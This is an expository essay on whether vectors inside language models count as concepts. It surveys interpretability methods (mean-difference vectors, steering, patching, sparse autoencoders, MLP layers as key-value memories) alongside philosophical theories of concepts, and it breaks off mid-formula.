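# When a vector inside a language model counts as a concept

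## Vectors in a language model, and what is meant by a concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In the process, it produces long lists of numbers called activation vectors. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, have found that particular vectors are associated with particular subjects, and they give them names such as a "France" vector, an "antonym" vector, or a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. These names suggest that the model has the concept of France, or of an antonym. Whether it does depends partly on what experiments show and partly on what we mean by a concept.

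Given the words "the capital of France is", a language model continues with "Paris". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, reports that replacing a vector for France inside the model with a vector for China made the model name China's capital instead, even though the words stayed the same. The same replacement changed its answers about the country's language and continent. The France vector therefore causes the model to say "Paris", in the sense that the model says something else when the vector is replaced. That vector might be the model's concept of France, or it might be something more modest, such as a cue that retrieves a few memorised answers.

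### How a transformer holds information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this starting vector is generic, so the token "France" gets the same one in a recipe and in a peace treaty. The model's layers then adjust the vector to its context, one after another.

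Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. The attention heads work in parallel and move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In "The capital of France is", a head at the position of "is" can bring over information from the position of "France". The MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. Every position has one vector, the residual stream, and the heads and MLP layers read from it and add their results back to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. At the position of "is", the token "Paris" should get the highest score.

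Since everything goes into one running sum, a single number in the vector need not stand for anything. Researchers usually assume that information lies along directions instead, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe as the linear representation hypothesis in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A direction is a fixed line through the space of possible activation vectors. One line might correspond to France and another to the past tense, and how far an activation vector extends along a line shows how strongly the model represents that thing at that point in its computation. A vector can extend along many lines at once, so it can represent France, a question about capitals and the English language simultaneously.

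There is room for more directions than there are numbers in the list if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. However, strong activity along one direction then produces a little spurious activity along others, which is called interference. Beckmann and Queloz call this packing, known as superposition, a useful working hypothesis that may turn out to be false.

### Making a France vector

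The simplest recipe for a candidate vector needs no training at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied it to a list of randomly chosen words. With France as the word, it goes like this:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about France." and record the residual stream at one chosen layer, on the token just before the reply begins.
2. Do the same with many other words in place of "France", and average the recordings.
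3. Subtract the average from the France recording.

In symbols, with $h(w)$ for the recording on the prompt about $w$ and $N$ other words:

$$v_{\text{France}} = h(\text{France}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(w_i)$$

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, the France prompt gave (5, 2, 9), and the other prompts averaged (5, 3, 1). The difference is (0, −1, 8). The first number was the same whatever the word, presumably because it has to do with being asked to tell about something, so the subtraction removes it and leaves whatever sets the France prompt apart. Real models use much longer vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the same method applied to 500 words in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each vector.

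The procedure varies between papers. The Anthropic team behind the France and China exchange also made vectors with "Tell me about", subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) instead uses the prompt "Here is a word:", records on the tokens of the word itself, subtracts the average over 99 other words and scales the result to length one. The two procedures may give vectors that point in different directions for the same word. A recording taken just before the reply may well contain the beginnings of what the model is about to say about France, which a recording taken on the word itself need not contain.

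"Mean-difference vector" is a safer name for the result than "concept vector", which papers often use, because it describes only how the vector was computed. Obtaining the vector does not show that the model has a matching concept, since the same subtraction would produce 5,376 numbers for an invented word such as "florp". Lindsey also points out that the vector's negative has no obvious interpretation, because the method compares one word with the average of many, not with an opposite.

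### Testing the vector

Researchers have three main ways of testing whether a candidate vector is related to France. The least intrusive is probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in activation vectors. To build one, researchers collect activations from texts that involve France and texts that do not, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new texts. The mean-difference vector can itself serve as a rough probe. They multiply each of its numbers by the corresponding number in a new activation vector and add up the products. A large total means that the activation extends far in the France direction.

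A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but Millière and Buckner stress that it does not show that the model uses that information. They contrast probing with an intervention by Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

Steering is the simplest intervention. While the model processes some unrelated text, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream:

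$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* sets it relative to the model's own activity, so that a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical token's residual stream and a strength of 4 adds one four times as long. The strength has to be chosen carefully, because a vector that is too weak has no visible effect and one that is too strong overwhelms the model. Lindsey found that at high strengths Claude Opus 4.1 became consumed by the injected word, reporting a faint speck of dust when the vector was for "dust", and that at still higher strengths it often produced garbled text.

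Any disturbance might change the output, so random vectors are a useful control. Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. When the vector was made from a word, the model detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a word's vector at strength 8. Even then, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, so a vector's direction matters as well as its length.

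*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* observes that it is unsurprising if a model can produce the word "bread" after a "bread" direction is added in a late layer. The same goes for "Paris". A vector added shortly before the final scores may only raise the score of one word, so a researcher who sees only that word come out cannot tell whether the vector also represents the word's meaning.

Patching replaces part of a model's activations with activations from another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of China is", save the residual stream at "China", and substitute it for the residual stream at "France" while the model runs on "The capital of France is". If the answer becomes "Beijing", the information that determines the answer passes through that part of the residual stream. A more precise version swaps only the amounts of two vectors. The researcher measures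 how much of the France and China vectors the residual stream contains, say 6 and 1, and changes the amounts to 1 and 6. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

The experiment with the capital used this finer version. The researchers chose its vectors by their average effect, over many contexts, on the words the model would go on to produce, rather than by the mean-difference recipe. They call these J-lens vectors. A result obtained with one kind of France vector may not hold for another.

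In these methods, the researcher chooses a concept first, such as France, and then looks for a vector. With sparse autoencoders, researchers find the vectors before deciding what they represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network, trained to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors from a few directions in a very large set. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction, or feature, and label it by what those texts have in common. Researchers still dispute whether the model really uses these directions. The problems Beckmann and Queloz list include features that fail to carry over to new data and features that are only statistical artefacts.

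### Concepts and conceptions

People use the word "concept" for two things. Someone's "concept of France" may mean everything they have stored about the country, such as its capital, language, food and rough shape on a map. Or it may mean the mental representation they reuse each time they think about France, whatever they are thinking about it. In *Concepts* (2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea reserves "concept" for the reusable representation. Following Ruth Millikan, he calls the stored information, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a conception.

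Shea makes this division because the information in play changes from one occasion to the next. A person planning to hunt birds draws on different knowledge from a person who wants to keep one as a pet, yet both are thinking about birds. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles has a mistaken conception, but on the theories of reference that Shea describes, their concept still refers to arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct them. By the same reasoning, a model that answered "Lyon" could still have the concept of France, and answering "Paris" shows only that a model can produce one item from a conception. Something similar can happen with vectors. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* that a model may form a correct internal representation and still give an incorrect answer.

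In the opening case, "Paris" belongs to the conception of France, and the France vector is a candidate for the concept. This division fits Anthropic's description of its findings, in which the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent once "France" is active among the directions in question.

Shea's definition asks for more than access, though. For him a concept is a recombinable element of deliberate conscious thought, although he allows that concepts may also turn up in non-conscious processing. Leaving consciousness aside, the demand that remains is that thinking can take the representation up and put it to new uses, and some representations fall short of that. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, so something in them sorts the sounds into categories. But hearing an /r/ does not require any representation of /r/ that the hearer could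 think with. (Not every philosopher starts from representations at all; some take a concept to be an ability.)

"The model has a vector for France" and "the model has the concept of France" are different claims. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, what that item stands for. They complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. The phrase "France vector" can cause the same confusion, because it names a vehicle after a content it may not have. Showing that a model has a vector for France, in the weak sense, only requires finding a direction that correlates with texts about France or pushes the output towards France. The claim that the model has the concept is about what the rest of the model can do with that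 direction.

Three different vectors could each make a model answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of an unnamed country. A "Paris" vector raises the score of that word whatever the question. A "French capital" vector supplies the answer to this question only. A "France" vector supplies the country, and the model then finds the capital as it would for any country. All three give the same answer to the capital question, but their effects differ when the question is about the country's language. The "Paris" vector still pushes the model towards "Paris", the "French capital" vector has no effect, and the "France" vector leads to "French". Swapping France for China passed this language test, which is evidence against the two simpler explanations in that case. It does not show whether the vector would work when the question is in another language, or in a thought that did not occur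 in training.

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have asked, in one form or another, for the following:

- Retrieval: the vector brings up a stored fact or a category name on cue, such as "Paris".
- Representation and error: the vector stands for France, so that its activation by a text about Belgium alone can count as a mistake.
- Stability across forms: the same vector serves whether France comes up in English or Chinese, in an open question or a multiple-choice one.
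- Recombination: a model that can represent "France is large" and has the concept of being poor can also represent "France is poor" (Gareth Evans's generality constraint).
- Inference: the vector helps to take the model from "she lives in France" to "she lives in Europe".
- Availability to many tasks: translation, description, comparison and recall can all draw on the same vector.

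## Which part of a model could be the concept

To apply any of these tests, we need to know which part of the model to test. Suppose a model is processing "The capital of France is". Its concept of France could be the activation vector at the word "France", or the direction this vector shares with activations from other texts about France. It could also be a region of activation space in which every activation is about France, or the weights, which are fixed in training and turn the token "France" into these activations. Or the concept could be the model's overall ability to use information about France, for example to tell it from Belgium and answer questions about it.

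A single activation seems too short-lived to be a concept, because the model would have a new concept of France in every prompt and none in between. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by distinguishing types from tokens (here "token" means a single occurrence, not a piece of text). Someone who says "chair" twice produces two tokens of one word type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2019) describes the same approach to mental representations, in which two people share a concept when each has a token of the same type of representation. Each France activation would then be one token of the concept, and a direction or region would describe what the tokens have in common. On this view, steering with the France vector creates an artificial token.

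Two separately trained models may both have a France vector, but there is no reason to expect their numbers to match, and the two vectors may not contain the same number of entries. The type therefore cannot consist in the numbers. If both vectors are for France, that must be because of how they relate to France or what they do in each model. Philosophers who take concepts to be abstract objects (the meanings of words, rather than anything in a head) make a similar point about people. Christopher Peacocke, whom Margolis and Laurence quote, holds that one concept can have different mental representations in different individuals.

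Unlike the other candidates, the weights persist when the model is not running. A sleeping person still has the concept of France, but a model that is not processing anything has no activations. If it still has concepts at that moment, the weights must hold them, and the France vector is only what the weights produce when a text involves France. However, the same weights also process China and the past tense, so it is hard to say which of them make up the concept of France. The vector's effect also depends on the weights. A France vector copied into a model with different weights would probably do nothing useful, because that model never learned to respond to it.

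### If concepts are abilities

Some philosophers hold that concepts are abilities. If they are right, no vector could be a concept, whether in a model or in a brain. The argument goes like this:

1. To have the concept of a dog is to be able to do certain things, such as tell dogs from other animals and draw inferences about them.
2. An ability belongs to an agent. It differs from the occasions on which the agent exercises it, and also from its vehicle, the underlying mechanism that accounts for those exercises.
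3. A vector is at most part of such a mechanism. It is not something the model can do.
4. Therefore no vector is a concept.

Kenny (2010) defends the first two premises in *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour*. He holds that a person who has mastered a word for dogs in some language has the concept of a dog, and that the brain is the vehicle of the human ability to form concepts.

Michael Dummett supported the first premise by attacking the alternative. If an image comes to mind when someone thinks about dogs, he argued, we still have to explain what makes the image stand for dogs. A second representation that interprets the image would itself need interpreting, so we may as well explain directly what the person can do. This worry seems less pressing for a transformer, because the next layer multiplies the France vector by fixed weights rather than interpreting it. We still have to explain why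 the vector stands for France, but we can appeal to its causes and effects instead of a second representation.

People who accept the first premise also disagree about which abilities count. Castellano reports that some philosophers have identified concepts with recognising a thing again, and others with classifying, recombining or drawing inferences in language. Bulov (2023), in *Metaphysics of concepts*, imagines a woman who talks competently about tomtits and their black heads but thinks they are mammals. He concludes that she lacks the concept because she cannot categorise tomtits properly. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the patient who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles but whose concept still refers to arthritis. Whether a model that makes one bad mistake about France has the concept of France would depend on which verdict we accept.

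The second premise also implies that a language model has no concepts, however well it answers questions about France, if it is not an agent in Bulov's sense. Bulov reserves abilities for agents, following Peter van Inwagen, who held that a computer's power to do a thousand calculations a second is a capacity, not an ability. We can avoid settling whether a language model is an agent by replacing "ability" with "capacity" throughout, which leaves the conclusion about vectors unchanged.

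The most natural reply is to accept the conclusion and say that the vector is the concept's vehicle, or part of it. Bulov himself distinguishes the concept DOG from the neural mechanisms it runs on. He holds that a concept includes a managing ability that coordinates others, such as recognising dogs, using the word "dog" and relating dogs to puppies and hounds, which suggests that a vehicle should support this coordination. He cites priming experiments in which people responded faster and more accurately to a word when the accompanying picture belonged to the same category. A vector that contributes to a model's answers about France's capital, language and continent would be a plausible vehicle for such coordination.

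The view that concepts are abilities and the view that they are mental representations are closer than they sound. Margolis and Laurence once listed Ruth Millikan as an abilities theorist, but they explain in *Notes to Concepts* that they moved her to the other side because the abilities she means are those of producing and using representations. They object that the abilities view does not explain how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, or what happens when they do. Looking for the vehicle of a concept is one way to address that objection.

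There might be no vector to find, though. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, borrows Daniel Dennett's notion of tacit representation. For example, a chess program might always move its knights legally even though no part of it encodes the rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose a move because of a deep search through possible continuations, without the reasons for the move being explicit anywhere inside it. A model could likewise handle the concept of France through many small circuits, without a France vector. Failing to find that vector would therefore not show that the model can't handle the concept.

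### Definitions that let vectors in

Interpretability researchers often use a much looser definition. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. Language and sex both qualify, because "king" can be changed to "roi" without changing the monarch's sex, or to "queen" without changing the language. Two concepts are causally separable when they can vary freely, so that all four combinations exist (here "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because one word cannot be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

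This definition lets them connect three things that researchers mean when they say that a direction represents a concept. One is that pairs of words differ in the same direction, another is that a probe can read the concept off, and the last is that steering can change it. They start from the formula by which a model computes the probability of the next word $y$ in the context $x$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ the vector for the word:

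$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ points the same way as $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$ and all similar differences. Then this direction also works as a probe, because its inner product with $\lambda(x)$ shows how strongly the model favours the female word in any such pair. To steer, we add to $\lambda(x)$ a vector whose inner product with the male–female direction is positive and whose inner product with the English–French direction is zero. This raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but leaves the probability of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. A probe trained in the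 ordinary way, however, could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men.

The same formula shows that angles between vectors can mislead. We can stretch the space of word vectors and adjust the context vectors to compensate without changing any probability. Training therefore does not determine which vectors are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. Park and colleagues propose a different way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from how the model's word vectors vary across the vocabulary. An argument that two concepts are similar because their vectors point in similar directions therefore depends on how the angle is measured.

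France fits the definition awkwardly because it is one value of a factor, the country under discussion, rather than a factor itself. The definition gives us a France-to-China vector. The exchange of France and China described earlier comes close to what the definition requires, since the country changed and the question did not. But the definition is also very easy to satisfy. Capitalisation would be a concept too, because whether a word is in capitals can change in isolation.

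Giunti and Garavaglia go further and call every token's vector a concept, at every stage of processing. They argue in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) that each position in the vector holds the value of some feature of the token, and they explain in *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) that these features need not mean anything to a human. They also call the operations that weights perform on these vectors "transforming concepts", so the weights may also count as concepts. This vocabulary suits their aim of describing how a transformer builds new operations out of its current input. It doesn't help in deciding about France, because it also makes the vectors for a comma and for "florp" concepts.

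Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, have a more ambitious aim. They argue that human concepts are probably vectors, because vectors can supply everything that psychologists have found concepts to need:

- Typicality. The vector for a robin can lie closer to the one for birds than a penguin's does. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is.
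- Relations. Adding "cars" minus "car" to "apple" gives roughly "apples", although critics have found flaws in this method.
- Theories and procedures. "Electron" gets its meaning from its connections to "charge" and "nucleus", and networks can learn such connections, as well as logic and programs.
- Definitions. Models can produce a definition from a word's vector.
- Concepts made up on the spot, such as presents for someone who has just published a book. A phrase gets a vector just as a word does.

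Structured thoughts seem harder to represent as a list of numbers. For these, they rely on vector symbolic architectures, which can pair two vectors by multiplying them position by position. For example, if France is (1, −1, −1, 1) and Paris is (1, 1, −1, −1), their product is (1, −1, 1, −1). Dividing that product by the France vector gives back the Paris vector, (1, 1, −1, −1). With long random vectors, one can add many such products together and still recover each pair, with some noise.

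I accept most of this as an argument that vectors are a suitable format for concepts. It does not show that a given vector in a language model is a concept, and Piantadosi and colleagues do not claim that it does. They hold that a vector gets its meaning only from its role in a larger computation. They also do not resolve a conflict between the pairing method, which works best when vectors are nearly perpendicular, and typicality, which requires similar things to have similar vectors.

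### Lines, circles and regions

So far a concept has been a point or a line, but a concept like "bird", which covers both robins and penguins, may be a region. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes later work in which Park and colleagues represent categories as polytopes, which are solids with flat faces and corners. If mammals, birds, reptiles and fish each have a vector, the tips of the four vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron, which represents the concept "kind of animal". By analogy, a France vector would be one corner of a solid with a corner for every country.

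Representing the days of the week seems to require a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days in order around a circle, and the months around another. Each day sits about 51 degrees from the next, which puts Thursday 154 degrees from Monday, so pushing an activation towards Monday must push it away from Thursday. We can still compute a mean-difference vector for each day, but treating the days as seven separate vectors obscures the fact that Sunday comes just before Monday, which a model needs to work out what day is two days after Saturday. In psychology, Roger Shepard similarly recovered the colour wheel from people's judgements of how alike pairs of colours are, and Piantadosi and colleagues mention work that found a circle for colours in GPT-3's similarity judgements too.

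Xiong's own proposal builds regions out of directions. Each attribute, such as being able to fly, has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and a thing with the vector $v$ has the attribute if

$$v \cdot d_m \geq \tau_m$$

The threshold cuts the space into two halves, and a concept is the region where the halves for all its attributes overlap. If birds are the things that fly, have feathers and lay eggs, then adding "hunts" gives a smaller region inside the first, for birds of prey. The regions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most specific concept that contains both and a most general concept contained in both.

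Xiong tested this on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition, using the WordNet dictionary and attribute labels from GPT-4o. On animals, directions found in Llama 3.1 8B predicted the attributes with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.5, compared with 45.3 for random directions. They predicted which category contains which with a score of 77.1, compared with 47.3 for random directions. The attribute score for events was lower, at 71.5. As with any probe, these results do not show that the model uses the regions.

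The examples of combined concepts are less convincing. The overlap of "horse" and "zebra" should contain things that are both, but the top results include "pony", "stallion" and "foal". Definitions also pose an old difficulty, since penguins are birds but do not fly. Xiong turns the thresholds into degrees, which helps with penguins but makes it less clear where a concept ends. In this framework, France is a single object with a position in the space, and "European country" is the region it falls in.

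### Counting concepts

If features are concepts, it should be possible to count them, but this is difficult. In the essay, the DeepMind researcher asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether a model that recognises greyhounds should also have a feature for them. The features a sparse autoencoder finds may depend on its size. Suppose that a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A small autoencoder might find these six. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, because training favours using few directions at a time and a single "red circle" direction can replace separate ones for "red" and "circle". In the extreme case, it would have one direction for every training example.

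By the same process, one "France" feature could split into features for French food, French football and the French Revolution. It would be odd to conclude that the model had lost the concept of France when the model hadn't changed. Features can also have a broader role than they appear to. The essay reports features that handled singular and plural nouns in one grammatical task, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. A label based on those texts would have missed the role these features played across several kinds of noun.

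For the coloured shapes, at least, we can ask which description fits the model. If it really has separate colour and shape directions, then

$$(\text{red}+\text{circle})-(\text{blue}+\text{circle}) = \text{red}-\text{blue} = (\text{red}+\text{square})-(\text{blue}+\text{square})$$

so the change that turns a red circle blue should also turn a red square blue. With nine unrelated directions, it has no reason to. This applies Park and colleagues' idea of changing one thing in isolation to the model instead of to the autoencoder's list, and it makes the number of concepts depend on what the model can vary separately.

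Concepts can also be counted by the information that vectors give access to. Machery (2026), reviewing Shea's *Concepts at the Interface*, writes that Shea treats different vehicles as the same concept when they connect to the same lasting body of information. By that standard, three France features could be one concept. Machery doubts that such a body of information has a boundary. Thinking about cats can make him think about poetry, and he asks why his knowledge of poetry is not part of the information that "cat" labels.

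### Doing without the word, or defining it several ways

In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), Machery went further and proposed that psychologists drop the notion of a concept. He uses the word for bodies of information, roughly what Shea calls conceptions, and argues that a person typically has several for the same category. For dogs, these might be a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), memories of particular dogs, and a theory of what makes something a dog. These have little in common and are used in different tasks, so he thinks psychologists who group them under one word will look for general laws that do not exist. The parallel advice to interpretability researchers would be to stop asking whether the France vector is a concept and to report what it does.

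That advice is sensible up to a point, but the argument depends on identifying concepts with the stored information. Shea does not identify them that way, so the variety of that information is no objection to his view. *Cognitive Ontology* (2023) suggests another way to keep the notion, which is to treat concepts as functional kinds. We tell these kinds apart partly by their history and partly by the distinctions and inferences they allow a thinker to make. Things with the same function can work in very different ways.

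In the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea says that "concept" is a theoretical term that we can define in more than one way, provided we say what each definition explains. He was replying to Sarah Fisher, who had pointed out that language models lack much of what surrounds concepts in human thinking, such as a spatial map and perhaps any representation of value. A narrow definition might require only that a representation can combine with others for any purpose, so young children, some animals and computer systems might have concepts. A wide definition would add rich stores of information, working memory, control of attention and the monitoring of one's own thinking. Having concepts in the wide sense, but not the narrow one, would help to explain how people reach new conclusions by imagining situations.

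He allows that even free combination might turn out not to be a feature of concepts. He identifies concepts by pointing to examples, the representations we use in deliberation, so if we discovered that these don't combine freely, they would still be concepts. On the narrow definition, a France vector could qualify if the model can combine it with whatever else it represents. No vector could meet the wide definition alone, because most of what that definition requires is in the rest of the system.

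## Retrieving a fact or a category

To retrieve something is to produce a stored item in response to a cue. A model that names Paris as the capital of France has almost certainly retrieved the answer, because it can't be worked out from the question. By contrast, a model asked to add 1,847 and 2,956 has to compute the result, since that sum probably wasn't in its training data. Language models meet the retrieval requirement more clearly than any other proposed requirement for having a concept, and the dispute is about how much this shows.

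### A memory small enough to check by hand

The simplest device that retrieves is an associative memory, a matrix that turns one vector (the key) into another (the value). Suppose we want to store two capitals. France has the key (1, 0) and Japan the key (0, 1), while Paris has the value (1, 0, 0) and Tokyo the value (0, 1, 0). To store a pair, we multiply the value by the transposed key, which gives a small matrix. Then we add the matrices:

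$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the France key gives (1, 0, 0), the vector for Paris. The Tokyo pair adds nothing because the two keys are perpendicular. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a transformer with a matrix like this in place of its MLP layer. The matrix stores which words tend to follow which, and it works because the word vectors are nearly perpendicular.

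The key (0.8, 0.6) is closer to France than to Japan but matches neither. $W$ returns (0.8, 0.6, 0), a blend of Paris and Tokyo in which Paris is stronger. If the system then picks the strongest city, it outputs "Paris" even if the key belongs to a third country that we never stored, because $W$ has no way to indicate that a key is missing.

Some questions can't be answered by multiplying by $W$. It has no input for the relation, so a question about the language of France would get "Paris" too. It also can't be used to find which country has Paris as its capital, because it takes keys with two numbers and the vector for Paris has three. The transposed matrix could be used for this, since $W^\top$ multiplied by (1, 0, 0) gives (1, 0), the key for France. The matrix therefore contains the information needed for the reverse question, but a system that only multiplies by $W$ never uses it.

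### MLP layers as memories

A transformer's MLP layer has a similar form. Leaving out some constants, its output for an activation vector $x$ is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where the keys $k_i$ are the rows of the layer's first weight matrix and the values $v_i$ come from its second. If $x$ points in roughly the same direction as a key, the layer adds the matching value to the residual stream. Otherwise that pair stays silent. (Many models use a smoother function than the maximum.)

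In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what a trained model had stored in these pairs. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and showed experts the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly. The experts found at least one pattern for every sampled key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes". More of the patterns in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

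The results for the values were less clear. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next words, and checked whether the top word matched the next word in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. In the upper layers it matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single pair. So we shouldn't expect to find one pair that stores "France, Paris". *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a memory of its training examples, so the form of the equation is also weak evidence for such a pair.

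Better evidence comes from changing the weights. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) disturbed a model's activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. Activations in the MLP layers mattered most. They then edited a middle MLP layer as if it were an associative memory. In our small example, we could move the French capital to Lyon, with the value (0, 0, 1), like this:

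$$W' = W + (v_{\text{Lyon}} - v_{\text{Paris}})\,k_{\text{France}}^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The France key now returns Lyon, and the Japan key still returns Tokyo. When researchers edited the real model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. But such edits can also change other facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact at the edited location.

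### From "France" to "Paris"

A memory in the MLP layers still leaves a gap, because the word "France" and the point where the model has to produce "Paris" are at different positions in the text. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced what happens in between. They used about 1,200 questions that GPT-2 answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, and found three steps:

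1. Early MLP layers add many pieces of related information to the residual stream at the last token of the subject. This is called enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract the answer from the enriched subject.

To test the first step, they looked at the 50 words that scored highest for the subject's activation vector. In the upper layers, close to half of them were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 lowered this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. However, a high-scoring word can be related to the subject without being a fact about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and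 "Bangkok".

The answer that attention extracts in the last step ranked, on average, around 1,000th among the words favoured by the subject's vector, so this step does more than copy the top-ranked word. Attention layers ranked the final answer first in their output at some point in 68.2% of the questions put to GPT-2, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Some attention heads also stored the pairing of subject and answer in their own weights, so facts are not confined to the MLP layers.

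A model can answer correctly by adding the outputs of parts that each use only the subject or only the relation. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies attention heads that raise the scores of answers of the right type, almost regardless of the subject. Suppose such heads add 2 points each to Paris, Rome and Tokyo because the question is about a capital, and information from "France" adds 2 points each to Paris, French and Europe. Paris then has the highest score, 4 points, although neither contribution was specific to the capital of France. This also explains why wrong capitals tend to rank high among a model's candidate answers.

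### One map for each relation

If a model had learned what "capital of" means in general, we might expect it to treat all countries alike. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such a general rule in the form of a linear map from the subject's vector $s$ to the vector for the answer:

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

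Each relation $r$ has its own matrix $W_r$ and constant vector $b_r$. "Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" estimates both from eight example subjects, by measuring how small changes in the subject's vector change the output, and then tests the resulting map on other subjects. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. The maps can also be used to change the model's answers. GPT-J continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and the map for instruments shows how to alter the Miles Davis vector so that the answer becomes "guitar". For other relations, such as a company's chief executive, the model often gave the right answer but the paper found no good linear map.

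A map that works for new countries may only be reading out what the model is already likely to say about each country, without capturing the relation between country and capital. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted such maps to OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The map for capitals agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for a person's father only 7.5%. They then used the prompt "{} is known for" to build a readout that estimated what the model was ready to say about each subject, without information about any particular relation. The higher this readout ranked the model's own answers, right or wrong, the better the maps tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

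This suggests that the capital map works so well because Paris is already prominent in the vector for France. A person's father is usually not among the things the person is known for, so the map has little to extract. The map's success therefore reveals more about how the model represents countries than about how it represents the relation "capital of". (The maps' scores are somewhat flattering, since Rohweder and colleagues chose the settings on the same subjects they scored.)

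### When the vector contains the facts

In our small memory, the France key is an arbitrary label and $W$ holds the fact. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that facts can be in the subject's vector instead. With Paris as (1, 0, 0) and French as (0, 1, 0), we could write France as

$$(1, 0, 0 \;|\; 0, 1, 0)$$

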